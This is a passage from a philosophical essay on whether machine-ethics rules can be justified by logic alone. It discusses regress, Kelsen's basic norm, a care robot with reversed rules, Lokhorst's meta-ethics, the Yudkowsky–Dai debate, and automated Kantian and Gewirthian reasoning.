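1. Never put the hospital's budget ahead of a patient's comfort.
2. Delaying pain medication to save money puts the budget ahead of a patient's comfort.
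3. So never delay pain medication to save money.

The proof gives the nurse a reason to accept its conclusion if she accepts the first two lines, but not if she doubts line 1, even if a computer has checked the proof. Steup makes the general point about beliefs in *Benign Infinity*, arguing that only a justified belief can justify another by inference. A conclusion can also have less support than either of its premises. Someone who is 90% confident in each of two premises can consistently be only 80% confident in what follows from them.

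Every statement entails itself, so the engineer could have used "Never delay pain medication to save money" as both the premise and the conclusion. A proof checker would accept this, but the nurse would learn nothing from it. The opposite rule, "Delay pain medication whenever that saves money," can be derived just as easily from "Do whatever saves money." Every rule follows from something, so having a derivation doesn't count in a rule's favor.

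The engineer's derivation is still useful because it gives the nurse a premise to test. Line 1 also implies, for example, that the hospital must give every patient a private room if that would make them more comfortable, whatever the cost. If the nurse finds this unacceptable, she has to reject or qualify line 1, and the rule about medication loses that support even if it is a good rule.

### Where a chain of reasons can end

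The nurse can ask for a reason for line 1, then for a reason for that reason, and so on. Klein's *Infinitism* describes three possible outcomes. The engineer may always need another reason, may return to a reason already given, or may reach one for which there is no further reason. Each outcome looks unsatisfactory. This is the *regress problem*, which philosophers trace to the ancient skeptic Agrippa.

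*Foundationalists* accept the stopping point. They hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and a foundationalist about ethics might offer "It is wrong to torture someone for fun" as an example. They must then distinguish a proper stopping point from a place where the speaker has run out of answers. If the foundationalist says that proper stopping points are self-evident, the nurse can ask why self-evident rules are likely to be correct. Foundationalists usually reply that such a belief is justified if it has the right feature, even if nobody proves that it does. But an engineer doesn't give a rule that feature by marking it as "basic" in a program.

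The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* describes "linear" coherentists as accepting circular justification, in which a finite chain of reasons repeats. Many coherentists instead think justification belongs to a whole set of beliefs that support one another, rather than passing from one belief to the next. The beliefs are like answers in a half-finished crossword, where each answer makes the others more likely. The ethical version is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust rules and judgments about cases until they fit together.

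*Infinitists* accept the endless chain of reasons, as long as no reason repeats, but they don't expect anyone to recite all of it. According to Turri (2015), they hold that no belief is fully justified until someone gives a reason for it, and that this applies even to the last reason given so far. They also think that reasoning generates justification instead of just passing it on, so they reject the principle that Steup uses to set up the problem. *Epistemic infinitism* (Aikin 2018) lists two main challenges to this view: whether it is a form of skepticism, and whether it is a complete theory of justification.

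The second challenge is pressing for rules because they are easy to derive. For example, a sequence can start with "Delay the drug, and 1 is a number," followed by "Delay the drug, and 1 and 2 are numbers," and continue this way forever. Each statement entails the one before it and none repeats, yet the sequence gives no support to delaying the drug. An infinitist therefore has to say which statements count as reasons, and can't do so by entailment alone.

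Peijnenburg and Atkinson suggest a practical test for when to stop looking for further reasons. A person can ignore a further reason if it would barely change the probability of the original belief, even if that reason isn't especially plausible in itself. *Infinite epistemic regress and internalism* (2014) objects that they don't solve the traditional problem because they drop some of the assumptions that create it. Applying their test to rules would also require assigning probabilities to rules, which makes sense only if rules can be correct or incorrect.

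In *The Structure of Justification*, Hasan also asks whether each view makes justification too easy or too hard to get. It would be far too easy if any valid derivation justified its conclusion, but none of the three positions includes that claim.

### Kelsen's basic norm

Legal systems contain unusually clear chains of this kind. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen asks why a hanging is an execution and not a murder. It is an execution because a court ordered it. The court's order is valid because it applies a criminal statute, and the statute is valid because a legislature enacted it under the constitution. That constitution may be an amended version of an older one, but the chain eventually reaches a first constitution, which no earlier law authorized.

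The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* follows a similar chain from a California statute to the state constitution and then to the US Constitution. The US Constitution describes itself as the supreme law of the land, but anybody could write that sentence into a document. Using it to justify the Constitution's authority would be like deriving a rule from itself.

Kelsen's answer is that lawyers *presuppose* a further norm, which he calls the basic norm. It gives them the missing premise:

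1. One ought to follow the constitution that is established and in effect.
2. This constitution is established and in effect.
3. So one ought to follow the legal order based on it.

The conclusion needs the second premise, which states a fact. But Kelsen, like Hume, thinks a fact alone can't be the reason why anyone ought to do something. That reason has to come from line 1, which no legislature enacted and no lawyer can derive from a higher law.

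In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen distinguishes two ways in which norms can depend on a basic norm. In a *static* system, people deduce particular norms from a general one, such as "Do not hurt your neighbor" from "Love your neighbor." In a *dynamic* system, the basic norm only determines who may create norms, and somebody then has to create them. Law is dynamic, so a law can have any content and still be legally valid. A care robot with the rule "Prevent serious harm" has a static premise. If its only rule were "Do what the ethics committee decides," it would have a dynamic one, and an engineer would have to ask the committee what the robot's duties are.

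Kelsen illustrates the end of the chain with a conversation that Duxbury (2007) quotes in *The Basic Norm*. A father tells his child to go to school. The child asks why, and the father answers that children ought to obey their fathers. The child asks why again, and the father answers that God has commanded it. The child then asks why anyone ought to obey God. Kelsen says this question is not allowed, because a believer has to presuppose the answer.

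Kelsen's view is less dogmatic than it might sound, because he doesn't claim that everybody has to accept the presupposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an anarchist can reasonably refuse to make it and see only power relations where others see law. An anarchist law professor can even describe what the law requires without approving of it.

Revolutions show that the presupposition can change. If rebels overthrow a king and people generally obey the new republic, lawyers start to presuppose that they ought to follow the republican constitution. If the rebellion fails, the same acts count as treason under the old constitution. The Stanford entry raises the worry that if what people obey determines the basic norm, Kelsen seems to be explaining legal validity by social facts. Kelsen replies that obedience is a condition of validity and not the reason for it,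 just as a person has to eat to stay alive but life is not the same as eating. This reply avoids deriving an "ought" from an "is", but it doesn't explain why people should change their presupposition when the facts change.

Kelsen later became dissatisfied with his own account. Duxbury reports that by 1964 Kelsen had come to think that every norm, including the basic norm, must express somebody's will. He concluded that lawyers have to imagine an authority who issued the basic norm. He called the basic norm a fiction, and a self-contradictory one, because it is supposed to authorize the highest authority and yet comes from a still higher one. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy objected that the imaginary authority would also need a norm to authorize it, and that norm would need another imaginary authority, which restarts the regress that the basic norm was meant to stop. Duxbury adds that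 a fiction at best lets lawyers proceed *as though* their laws were valid.

### The care robot with its rules reversed

An engineer who can't derive a first rule might hope that consistency will at least exclude the bad ones. The care robot provides a simple test. Replace each of its rules with an opposite that the robot breaks exactly when it keeps the original:

- X1: Let serious harm happen.
- X2: Act against what the patient has agreed.
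- X3: Deceive.

The robot can still accept the patient's refusal (A), call a nurse against her wishes (B) or hide the drug in her food (C). It cannot yet persuade her (D).

| State | Original rules broken | Reversed rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| A | R1 | X2 and X3 |
| B | R2 | X1 and X3 |
| C | R2 and R3 | X1 |
| D (not yet reachable) | None | X1, X2 and X3 |

Under the original rules, B dominated C because C had B's fault and one more. Now B has C's fault and one more, so C dominates B. The robot has two preferred states, A and C, so it may hide the drug but may not call the nurse. If persuasion becomes possible, it will be the worst option.

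The reversal applies to every strict ranking. Each state now breaks exactly the rules it used to keep, so a state that used to break only some of the rules another broke now breaks every rule the other breaks, and at least one more. The ranking procedure is the same, and a proof checker would find no mistake in either derivation.

The reversed rules are also consistent, because a robot could obey all three at once. Suppose the patient has agreed to take her dose. The robot secretly pours it away and tells her that it has mixed the drug into her tea. She comes to serious harm because the robot deceived her and went against what she had agreed to.

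We can also show this without inventing a case. Suppose the reversed rules alone led to a contradiction. Swapping "serious harm happens" with "serious harm does not happen" throughout the proof, and doing the same for the other two rules, would give a proof that the original rules lead to a contradiction. So if the original set is consistent, the reversed one is too.

Nobody would want to run a hospital on the reversed rules, and patients would soon stop accepting the robot's help. These objections concern what the rules require, and they assume that patients' health and trust matter. A coherentist can say that a good rule set must fit our judgments about particular cases as well as be consistent, and that the reversed set fits them terribly. That may be a good reason to reject the reversed set, but it comes from our judgments about cases rather than from the requirement of consistency.

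Kelsen says that we don't accept "Lie whenever you find it useful" as a valid norm because it is neither self-evident nor derivable from another valid norm. We can easily derive it from "Do whatever you find useful," but that would justify it only if the premise were itself a valid norm, and a proof can't show that it is.

### A machine that examines its own moral logic

Perhaps a machine could do better if it reasoned about its rules as well as from them. The philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst has designed a small example, which he calls computational meta-ethics. He worries that the standards people give to robots may be inconsistent or incomplete, and he thinks a robot might be able to check some of them more reliably than its designers can.

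His imagined robot contains a fixed set of principles about obligation, taken from the first system of deontic logic, which Ernst Mally published in 1926. It also contains seven ordinary logics, which differ in the inferences they allow from "if … then" statements. A monitoring module combines Mally's principles with one logic at a time, then runs theorem provers that try to prove certain test statements and other programs that look for counterexamples.

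There are four tests. The robot should *not* be able to prove any of these:

- Whatever is the case ought to be the case.
- Whatever ought to be the case is the case.
- If you ought to do one thing or another, then there is one of them in particular that you ought to do.

The last of these would mean that a nurse who ought to give a drug by mouth or by injection is never free to choose between them. The robot *should* be able to prove that if something ought to be so, it is not the case that its opposite ought to be so.

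| Logic | What is, ought to be | What ought to be, is | No free choice | No conflicting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak strict implication | Provable | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic | Provable | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| Intuitionistic logic | Provable | Not provable | Not provable | Provable |
| R | Not provable | Not provable | Not provable | Not provable |
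| RM | Not provable | Not provable | Provable | Not provable |
| RM3 | Not provable | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| KR | Not provable | Not provable | Not provable | Provable |

Only KR passes all four tests, so the robot selects it. This work is useful, and some of it would be hard to do by hand. For Łukasiewicz's logic, the software took several hours to find proofs of the first two statements, and each proof was about a hundred lines long. A robot may not always get an answer, because R and KR are *undecidable*, meaning that no program can determine for every statement whether it is provable in them. Lokhorst notes that it would be fatal for a hospital robot to wait forever, although this didn't happen with these four statements.

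The robot compares logics by a standard that Lokhorst took from Mally and his commentators. It can't question that standard, because the monitoring module is fixed, but people can. The test about conflicting duties excludes R, but a philosopher who believes in real moral dilemmas would not want a logic that rules them out. In the 1960s Kelsen came to think that two conflicting legal norms can both be valid.

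Lokhorst also suggests testing whether a logic allows steps from purely factual statements to statements about obligation. Of the seven logics, only R with Mally's principles avoids all such steps. KR fails this test because in KR a contradiction implies everything, including any obligation. (Russell's version of Hume's law would allow that, since no model makes a contradiction true.) R has already failed the test about conflicting duties, so a robot that used all five tests would reject every logic on the list, and somebody would have to decide which test to drop.

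None of the tests depends on what a rule is about. "Do not deceive" and "Deceive" are both statements of the form "It ought to be that p," and the robot would reason from either in the same way. Lokhorst describes his design as a proof of concept and suggests that later versions could use other criteria, but people would have to choose those as well.

### Yudkowsky and Dai on whether morality is logic

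In December 2012, two writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether morality is logical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *By Which It May Be Judged*, imagines three people who find a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks fairness means taking everyone's ideas of fairness equally into account. Yudkowsky says that in such a simple case fairness is just the procedure of dividing equally, which gives each person a third. He thinks Xannon's idea is circular, like defining numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number.

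Zaire might complain that Yudkowsky has assumed his own definition of fairness. Yudkowsky compares this to complaining about the axiom that two different numbers never have the same successor. In his view, axioms like this one specify which subject people are discussing and are not unjustified assumptions. Equal division does the same for fairness.

Yudkowsky argues for a similar view of morality in general. He says that neither a change to the physical world nor a command from God would make it good to slaughter babies. He concludes that what is right must be a logical fact, not a physical one, and that moral judgment rests entirely on logic.

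Wei Dai replied in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012) that moral reasoning doesn't resemble logical reasoning. In mathematics, people can reliably check a proof, and once they have checked one in a consistent system, they needn't worry that somebody will prove the opposite. But one moral argument often reverses another. Dai suspects that a person who heard the same arguments in a different order or in a different mood might reach completely different conclusions.

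Much of this dispute is about the word "logical". Yudkowsky calls a subject logical if it is abstract and axioms could specify it, while Dai calls a way of reasoning logical if it has proofs that people can check. Both could be right. For example, whether a given program halts is a mathematical fact, but there is no general method for finding it. In a comment that appears to be his, Yudkowsky says that his own moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes other people share and are not derivations from axioms, which concedes most of Dai's claim about method.

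One of Dai's later comments identifies a remaining disagreement, over how to make a vague moral concept precise. He points out that the reasoning people use to do this differs from the reasoning they use once the concept is precise. If "fair" means "divided equally," anyone can work out the shares, but persuading Zaire that it ought to mean this takes a different kind of argument.

Yudkowsky recognizes the problem. He says that people who disagree about fairness may have miscalculated or have the facts wrong, but they may also use the word for different procedures. In that last case, he thinks, they want different things and are not really disagreeing about fairness. An engineer building a pie-cutting robot for three such people still has to pick a procedure.

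Yudkowsky's example of a rival ordering is Clippy, an imaginary agent that ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain. He says that life really is better than paperclips, because "better" refers to an ordering that puts life higher. Clippy makes no logical mistake, since it is using a different ordering. Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, objects that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Yudkowsky could answer that he is only saying what the word means. But the reversed care robot could have a word for its own ordering too. Both words could be used without logical error, and logic would give no reason to prefer either ordering.

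Pigliucci thinks the axioms come from biology, in particular from the needs and goals of conscious social animals. Biology may explain why people care more about children than about paperclips. But that explanation is descriptive, so deriving a rule from it requires a bridge premise, such as the claim that people ought to promote what social animals need.

He also criticizes Dai for treating logic as only deduction, when logicians also study inductive and probabilistic reasoning. He adds that people's refusal to accept evolution or the safety of vaccines doesn't show that biology and medicine are illogical. This is a fair reply to Dai's point about disagreement, and it raises the question of what would count as evidence for a first rule.

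### Unproved starting points in mathematics and science

Perhaps this problem is no worse for ethics than for other subjects. Mathematicians don't prove their axioms, and scientists don't prove that nature will keep behaving as it has. When someone suggested that morality is at best axiomatic, a commenter on Dai's essay replied that the same is true of Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the counting numbers, which is "as logical as can be."

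The comparison holds for the regress problem. Proofs in every subject start from unproved assumptions, so it would be unreasonable to reject a moral rule just because nobody has proved it. The comparison also holds, to some extent, for disagreement. Another commenter points out that the Pythagoreans, who lived before anyone had defined numbers rigorously, disagreed about whether irrational numbers exist. Later mathematicians made the concepts precise, and someone might eventually do the same for morality. Dai agrees that this could happen but says nobody knows how to do it yet.

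Mathematicians can often avoid choosing between conflicting axioms. In flat geometry, a line has exactly one parallel through any point not on it. In other geometries, it has none or many, and a mathematician can study all of these geometries. However, a care robot can't obey both "Do not deceive" and "Deceive," so its designer has to choose between them.

Physicists have to choose a geometry when they describe actual space, but measurements can guide the choice. Kelsen draws this contrast when he says that we accept "A physical body expands when heated" because experience confirms it. Experience can also refute a hypothesis. If heat were matter with weight, a hot object would get lighter as it cooled, and weighing it on a good enough scale shows that it doesn't. But when a robot deceives its patient, it breaks the rule against deception without providing any evidence that the rule is wrong.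 Kelsen sees no contradiction between saying that someone ought to tell the truth and saying that he is lying.

One possible reply is that moral judgments test rules the way observations test theories. Most people are confident that hiding the drug is worse than calling the nurse, and this judgment counts against the reversed rules roughly as a reading on a scale counts against a theory of heat. But someone who accepts the reversed rules may not share the judgment, whereas both sides in a dispute about heat can read the same number on the scale. The contrast isn't absolute, because scientists also rely on theory when deciding whether to trust an instrument.

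Another commenter on Dai's essay proposes judging moral views by their results. He argues that people who get their mathematics badly wrong soon run into trouble, so if some moral views are more correct than others, societies that hold the more correct ones should do better. He doesn't see evidence of this in history. Someone replies that "doing better" needs a measure. If the measure is human well-being, the test already includes a moral view, and if it is national income, it's unclear why we should expect morality to maximize it.

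Arithmetic may have made more progress than ethics partly because the counting numbers are among the simplest structures people can think about, while human preferences are among the most complicated. Mathematics also has hard questions, such as which sets really exist, including the enormous infinite sets called large cardinals. Dai offers this question as another subject that people may be unable to reason about carefully, and it is probably a closer match for ethics than arithmetic is.

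Someone can use these comparisons to defend starting from an unproved rule, but not to choose which rule to start from. An engineer who programs the care robot to deceive its patients can also point out that mathematicians don't prove their axioms. A hospital that wants the robot to be honest needs a reason that doesn't support the opposite rule equally well.

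## Attempts to obtain rules from consistency alone

A robot can consistently follow the rule "Deceive," so checking a rule set for contradictions doesn't exclude bad rules. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore test whether an agent could follow a rule while everyone else followed it too, or whether anyone who acts for reasons could reject the rule without contradicting themselves. If such a test worked without moral premises, an engineer could get a first rule from reasoning alone.

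### Kant's test on a false promise

The best-known test is Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells people to act only on maxims that they can also will as a law for everyone. A *maxim* is the principle on which somebody acts, including what they do and why.

Olson applies it to Karli, who needs money to travel. She is thinking of promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, though she has no intention of doing so. The test has three steps:

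1. State the maxim: "I will make a false promise to repay, in order to get travel money."
2. Imagine a world in which everyone who wants travel money does this.
3. Check whether Karli could still get the money this way in that world.

She couldn't, because nobody would believe her, so she must not make the promise. The test is whether she can will that world and her own maxim together without contradiction, regardless of whether she would enjoy living there.

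Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. On the *logical* reading, Karli's maxim fails because the practice of promising would no longer exist. This reading has trouble ruling out violence, since people could still kill even if everyone else did. On the *practical* reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone adopted it.

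*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) illustrates the practical reading with a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. Every mother could do this, but if they all did, this mother's own life would not be secure, because her own mother might have killed her as an infant. This correctly rules out the killing, though it is odd that the explanation concerns the mother's safety and not the children's.

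### What a machine needs to run the test

In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) considers a machine that sorts actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. He warns that the check may be vacuous because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

Karli's case shows why. Suppose the machine has only these two statements:

- Karli makes a false promise to get travel money.
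- Everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to get it.

A rule that everyone make false promises to get money is logically consistent by itself. To derive a contradiction, the machine must also be told that a promise brings in money only if somebody believes it, and that nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them falsely. Powers suggests adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, but the verdict then depends on what the engineer adds.

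He also notes that the reasoning may be non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, the promise might still work if Jan would give Karli the money whether or not she believed her. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) compares three ways to run the test: the machine could deduce actions directly from facts, use commonsense rules that allow exceptions, or reason the way people revise their beliefs.

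The answer set program in Ganascia's *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007) contains an added rule that is more than a fact. If "I" adopt the maxim of lying when someone questions me, everyone else gets the same maxim, and the program then marks everyone who has it as untrustworthy.

A world without trust is unpleasant but not contradictory, so Ganascia adds a requirement that an ideal world contain at least one person whom others can trust. This requirement, which rules out the lying maxim, is a substantive premise about what kind of society is acceptable.

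Under the program, a householder then has to tell the truth to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a friend of the householder hiding inside. Kant defended the same notorious conclusion against the French writer Benjamin Constant.

### The universal law as an axiom

Singh reaches the opposite verdict about the murderer with a more detailed formalization, written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It starts from these definitions:

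- A maxim is a triple (C, A, G), read as "In circumstances C, do act A for goal G."
- An agent *wills* a maxim if the agent does A whenever C holds.
- A maxim is *effective* for an agent if G comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
- A maxim is *not universalizable* if it is not effective when everyone wills it.

All four definitions describe behavior and its results. The Formula of Universal Law then connects them to a prohibition. For every maxim M and agent s:

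if M is well formed, then (M is not universalizable for s → M is prohibited for s)

A maxim is well formed if its circumstances don't already include the act or the goal. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" fails this condition. Singh added the condition after finding that the formula leads to a contradiction without it.

Before adding the formula to an existing deontic logic, Singh used the model finder Nitpick to check whether it already held there, and found that it did not. Someone can therefore accept the whole logic, agree that a maxim is not universalizable, and still deny that it is prohibited. The formula has to be added as an axiom, and it is the bridge premise that Hume's law leads us to expect. Nitpick also found a model of the enlarged logic, so the axiom is consistent with the rest.

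In the enlarged logic, a lie differs from a joke in that its goal requires somebody to believe a falsehood. Given the premise that nobody would believe a falsehood if everyone uttered it, Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

Singh uses Isabelle to prove that lying to the murderer at the door is permissible. The argument follows Korsgaard, who points out that a murderer normally hides his plans, so the householder's maxim is to lie to a liar. The proof assumes that the murderer believes the householder, that people don't believe what they take to be a lie, and that everyone would notice if everyone adopted a maxim. The lie would still work even if everyone lied to liars, because the murderer thinks nobody knows he is lying and so would not expect to be lied to.

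Korsgaard accepts that this argument fails if the murderer announces his intentions, and thinks the householder should then refuse to answer. Most people would probably say that a murderer who admits his intentions has no more right to the truth than one who hides them.

### A logic of willing and causing

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic tries to derive the contradiction from general principles about agency. It has operators for doing an action, for an action's causing a result, for willing a result, and for acting *for* a purpose. The main rules are:

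- If an action causes a result, the result is true whenever somebody does the action.
- An agent who wills something does not will its opposite.
- An agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
- An agent has to be alive to will anything.
- If an agent acts for a purpose, the agent wills that purpose and the action causes it.

A substitution turns a maxim M into its universal law, UL(M), by replacing names with variables. Karli's maxim becomes "Everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody." With Γ as the description of the world, permission has this definition:

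Perm(M) if and only if Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

Here ⊬ ⊥ means "does not prove a contradiction." A maxim is permissible if the agent can will it together with its universal law, and impermissible otherwise. An action is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

Olson works through three maxims by hand.

| Karli's maxim | Facts that the proof uses | What Karli wills |
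|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Somebody else wants travel money. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. | That her promise gets her the money, and that it does not |
| Murder the other candidate to get a job and keep it securely | Somebody else wants the job ahead of Karli. Murder secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer. | That the murder secures her the job, and that it does not |
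| Never help anyone, in order to have leisure time | Everyone wants leisure time. Nobody stays alive without help from someone else. | That she is alive, and that she is not |

In the promise and murder cases, the contradiction concerns the purpose in the maxim. Kantians say that such a contradiction creates a perfect duty, which forbids the action outright. In the helping case, the contradiction concerns being alive, which is necessary for willing any purpose. This creates an imperfect duty, so Karli has to help some people sometimes.

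The logic can also distinguish between similar actions. If Karli is a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save his life, her maxim still works when everyone adopts it, so nobody has to write an exception for surgery into a rule against harm.

Olson describes the background facts as non-normative, which seems fair. The normative premise is the definition of "Perm." An agent could accept everything else in the logic and still deny that failing this test makes a maxim impermissible. Olson himself calls the formula Kant's central moral axiom.

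The last fact about promises is also too strong. It implies that a single false promise stops everyone from believing any promise to repay. If Γ includes the fact that somebody once made a false promise, then no promise to repay can get anyone money. Karli's *honest* promise would then be impermissible too, because in willing her maxim she wills that the promise works. Olson recognizes that people can still trust promises when a few are false, and he plans to add expressions for "most" and "few."

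Missing facts have the opposite effect. If a machine had no information that anyone else wanted the job, it would find no contradiction in the murder maxim and would classify it as permissible. Olson includes the fact that others want the job because Karli can never be certain that she has no rivals. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but a person has to supply it to the machine.

### Reasons that everyone could act on

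In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim look for principles that do not rely on moral intuition, which they consider too inconsistent to train a machine on. They begin with the idea that an action differs from mere behavior because the agent has reasons for it. An *action plan*, C(a) ⇒ A(a), means that agent a takes conditions C to be sufficient reason for action A.

Their main premise is the universality of reason. If I take certain reasons to justify an action for me, I have to accept that they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. From this they draw a generalization principle. In the version that Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, give, a plan is generalizable if and only if:

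◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

P means "it is physically possible that," and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that." So the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could have the same plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent still acted on them.

Both papers apply the principle to a shopper who steals a watch:

1. The shopper's plan is "If I want an item on display and can get away with stealing it, I will steal it."
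2. Suppose that everyone has this plan.
3. Shops would then install security measures.
4. The shopper could no longer get away with the theft, so one of the reasons for it would not apply.
5. The shopper therefore can't rationally believe that the formula is true of this plan, and the theft is unethical.

Line 3 is a factual claim, and Kim and colleagues suggest checking it by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. In their view, ethics supplies the formula and observation shows whether a plan satisfies it.

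The formula goes further than the universality of reason, though. A thief can agree that anyone else who could get away with stealing would be equally justified in doing it. She can get away with it because most people don't steal, and she can believe this without contradiction. A contradiction appears only if her reasons must also still hold when everyone acts on them. This requirement is attractive because it stops people from exploiting the honesty of others, but it is a moral requirement. Kim and colleagues say that they do not defend their principles in the paper, or the premise that the structure of action can reveal them.

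They also have an autonomy principle, which forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans without informed consent. Agent a's plan C ⇒ A is consistent with agent b's plan C′ ⇒ A′ when:

◇ₐP(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

The symbol □ₐ means "rationality requires agent a to believe that." The two plans are consistent if a can rationally believe that both actions could happen together, or that the reasons for them could not both apply. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the road to catch a bus if no cars are coming, and a passerby pulls her out of the path of a car she has not noticed. The plans are consistent even though the actions conflict, because her plan applies only when no cars are coming.

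The argument for this principle is that if I interfere with your plans for some reason, I have to endorse your interfering with mine for the same reason. I would then be deciding not to do what I have decided to do. But accepting that someone is justified in trying to stop me is different from deciding to be stopped. A chess player can think her opponent is justified in attacking her king and still decide to defend it.

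### A patient who refuses her medicine

Hooker and Kim test their principles on a case from Michael and Susan Anderson, whose system learns principles from ethicists' judgments. A patient refuses a scheduled dose that would make her a little more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons treat notifying the supervisor as a violation of her autonomy.

Hooker and Kim disagree because telling the supervisor does not stop the patient from doing anything she plans to do. She may prefer that the supervisor not know, but a preference is not an action plan. Their utilitarian principle requires the plan with the greatest expected utility among those that pass the other two tests. They assume that notifying has greater utility and is generalizable, so it follows that the machine should notify the supervisor.

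They then change the case so that notification costs the patient some privileges, and compare two policies:

- Notify the supervisor if the patient misses her dose.
- Notify the supervisor if the patient misses her dose *and* has given informed consent to notification.

Suppose a patient plans to use her privileges after missing a dose if she has *not* consented to notification. The policy that doesn't require consent interferes with her plan, but the one that does require it doesn't interfere, because it applies only to patients who have consented and her plan applies only if she has not. The staff still have to make sure patients understand what they are agreeing to and have a realistic alternative.

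This account clearly explains why consent matters, but it depends on what autonomy covers. One of the care robot's rules was to act only as the patient had agreed, and calling a nurse against her wishes broke that rule. On Hooker and Kim's account, the call would violate her autonomy only if it interfered with something she planned to do. Both views of autonomy are consistent. Hooker and Kim write that their method calls on human judgment "only in matters of fact," but no fact about the patient settles whether respecting her includes respecting her wishes about who knows what.

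### One action, many maxims

According to Millgram, recent Kantians treat the universal-law test as a procedure whose first step is to identify the maxim. The maxim chosen can determine the result. Singh discusses a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. His maxim passes, because people would still trust one another if only the John Does lied. We could exclude morally irrelevant circumstances from maxims, but we would first need to know which ones those are.

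Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly for this reason, but the description of the action causes the same problem. When Karli murders Jan, she also destroys a collection of cells, and a maxim that describes her action this way might pass. Olson concludes that his logic reduces the need for human moral intuition but may not remove it.

Hooker and Kim answer that a plan must state the agent's reasons as generally as is accurate. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren when he is late for an appointment with his boss. A plan covering only appointments with bosses would pass, because that situation is rare. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, his real reason is that he wants to be on time. If every driver used the siren for that reason, the city would crack down, so his plan fails. This requirement stops people from disguising their reasons,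 but a driver whose reasons really are that narrow would still pass.

Harmless plans can also fail the test of generalizability. A nurse plans to eat at eleven because the canteen is empty then. If everyone did this, the canteen would be full, so her plan is not generalizable. If she instead plans to eat whenever the canteen is quiet, her plan passes, because people with that plan would eat at different times. It is hard to believe that whether she may ethically eat at eleven depends on which description of her plan is accurate.

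Some terrible maxims pass the practical version of Kant's test. A man might kill an enemy because he wants him dead, without caring whether he himself survives. He would still achieve his purpose if everyone killed their enemies. The autonomy principle does condemn him, because killing interferes with the victim's plans. However, that principle does not adequately account for risk. Kim and colleagues discuss a driver who has to brake suddenly for a pedestrian while another car follows closely. They say that braking is consistent with the other driver's plans because a collision might not happen, "even if this is improbable." Braking seems right, but the same reasoning would permit an action that was 99% likely to injure someone.

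*Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) proposes that transformer models, the kind of neural network behind current language models, could form maxims that take morally salient facts into account. This might work in practice, but a model trained on human writing would pick up people's views about which facts are salient, so moral judgments would shape the maxim before the consistency test began.

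### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth avoids the choice of a maxim by starting from the bare fact that somebody acts for a purpose. His conclusion, the *Principle of Generic Consistency*, is that every agent has to accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reconstruct the argument in Isabelle/HOL. An agent reasons roughly as follows:

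1. I act voluntarily for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. My purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them, meaning a right that puts others under a duty.
6. So every agent who acts for purposes has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

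The word "I" needs special treatment because it refers to whoever says it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use a logic from the philosopher David Kaplan in which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it, as "I am here now" is. If the reasoning in lines 1 to 5 works for whoever says "I," it works for every agent, which is how Gewirth reaches line 6 without assuming a universal moral principle.

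The software found some minor problems in Gewirth's argument and helped to fix them. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, a 2019 paper on the wider project, reports that the steps of the formal proof correspond to the steps of Gewirth's own argument. So the argument is valid once all its premises are explicit. In plain words, it needs at least these:

- Agents value whatever they act for.
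- Agents who value a purpose also value what they need to achieve it.
- Every purpose requires freedom and well-being.
- If an agent necessarily values something as a condition of acting at all, others ought not to interfere with it.

The last premise moves from what an agent values to what other people ought to do, and much of the dispute about Gewirth concerns this step. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug to survive. Each values getting it as a condition of doing anything else, but neither has to think the other has a duty to give it up.

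Gewirth argues that an agent who denied having the right would have to accept that others may take away her freedom, which conflicts with regarding it as necessary. A critic can reply that she could deny that others have any duty to her and still badly want them to leave her alone. If she makes no claims about duties, she has no such claim to extend to other people.

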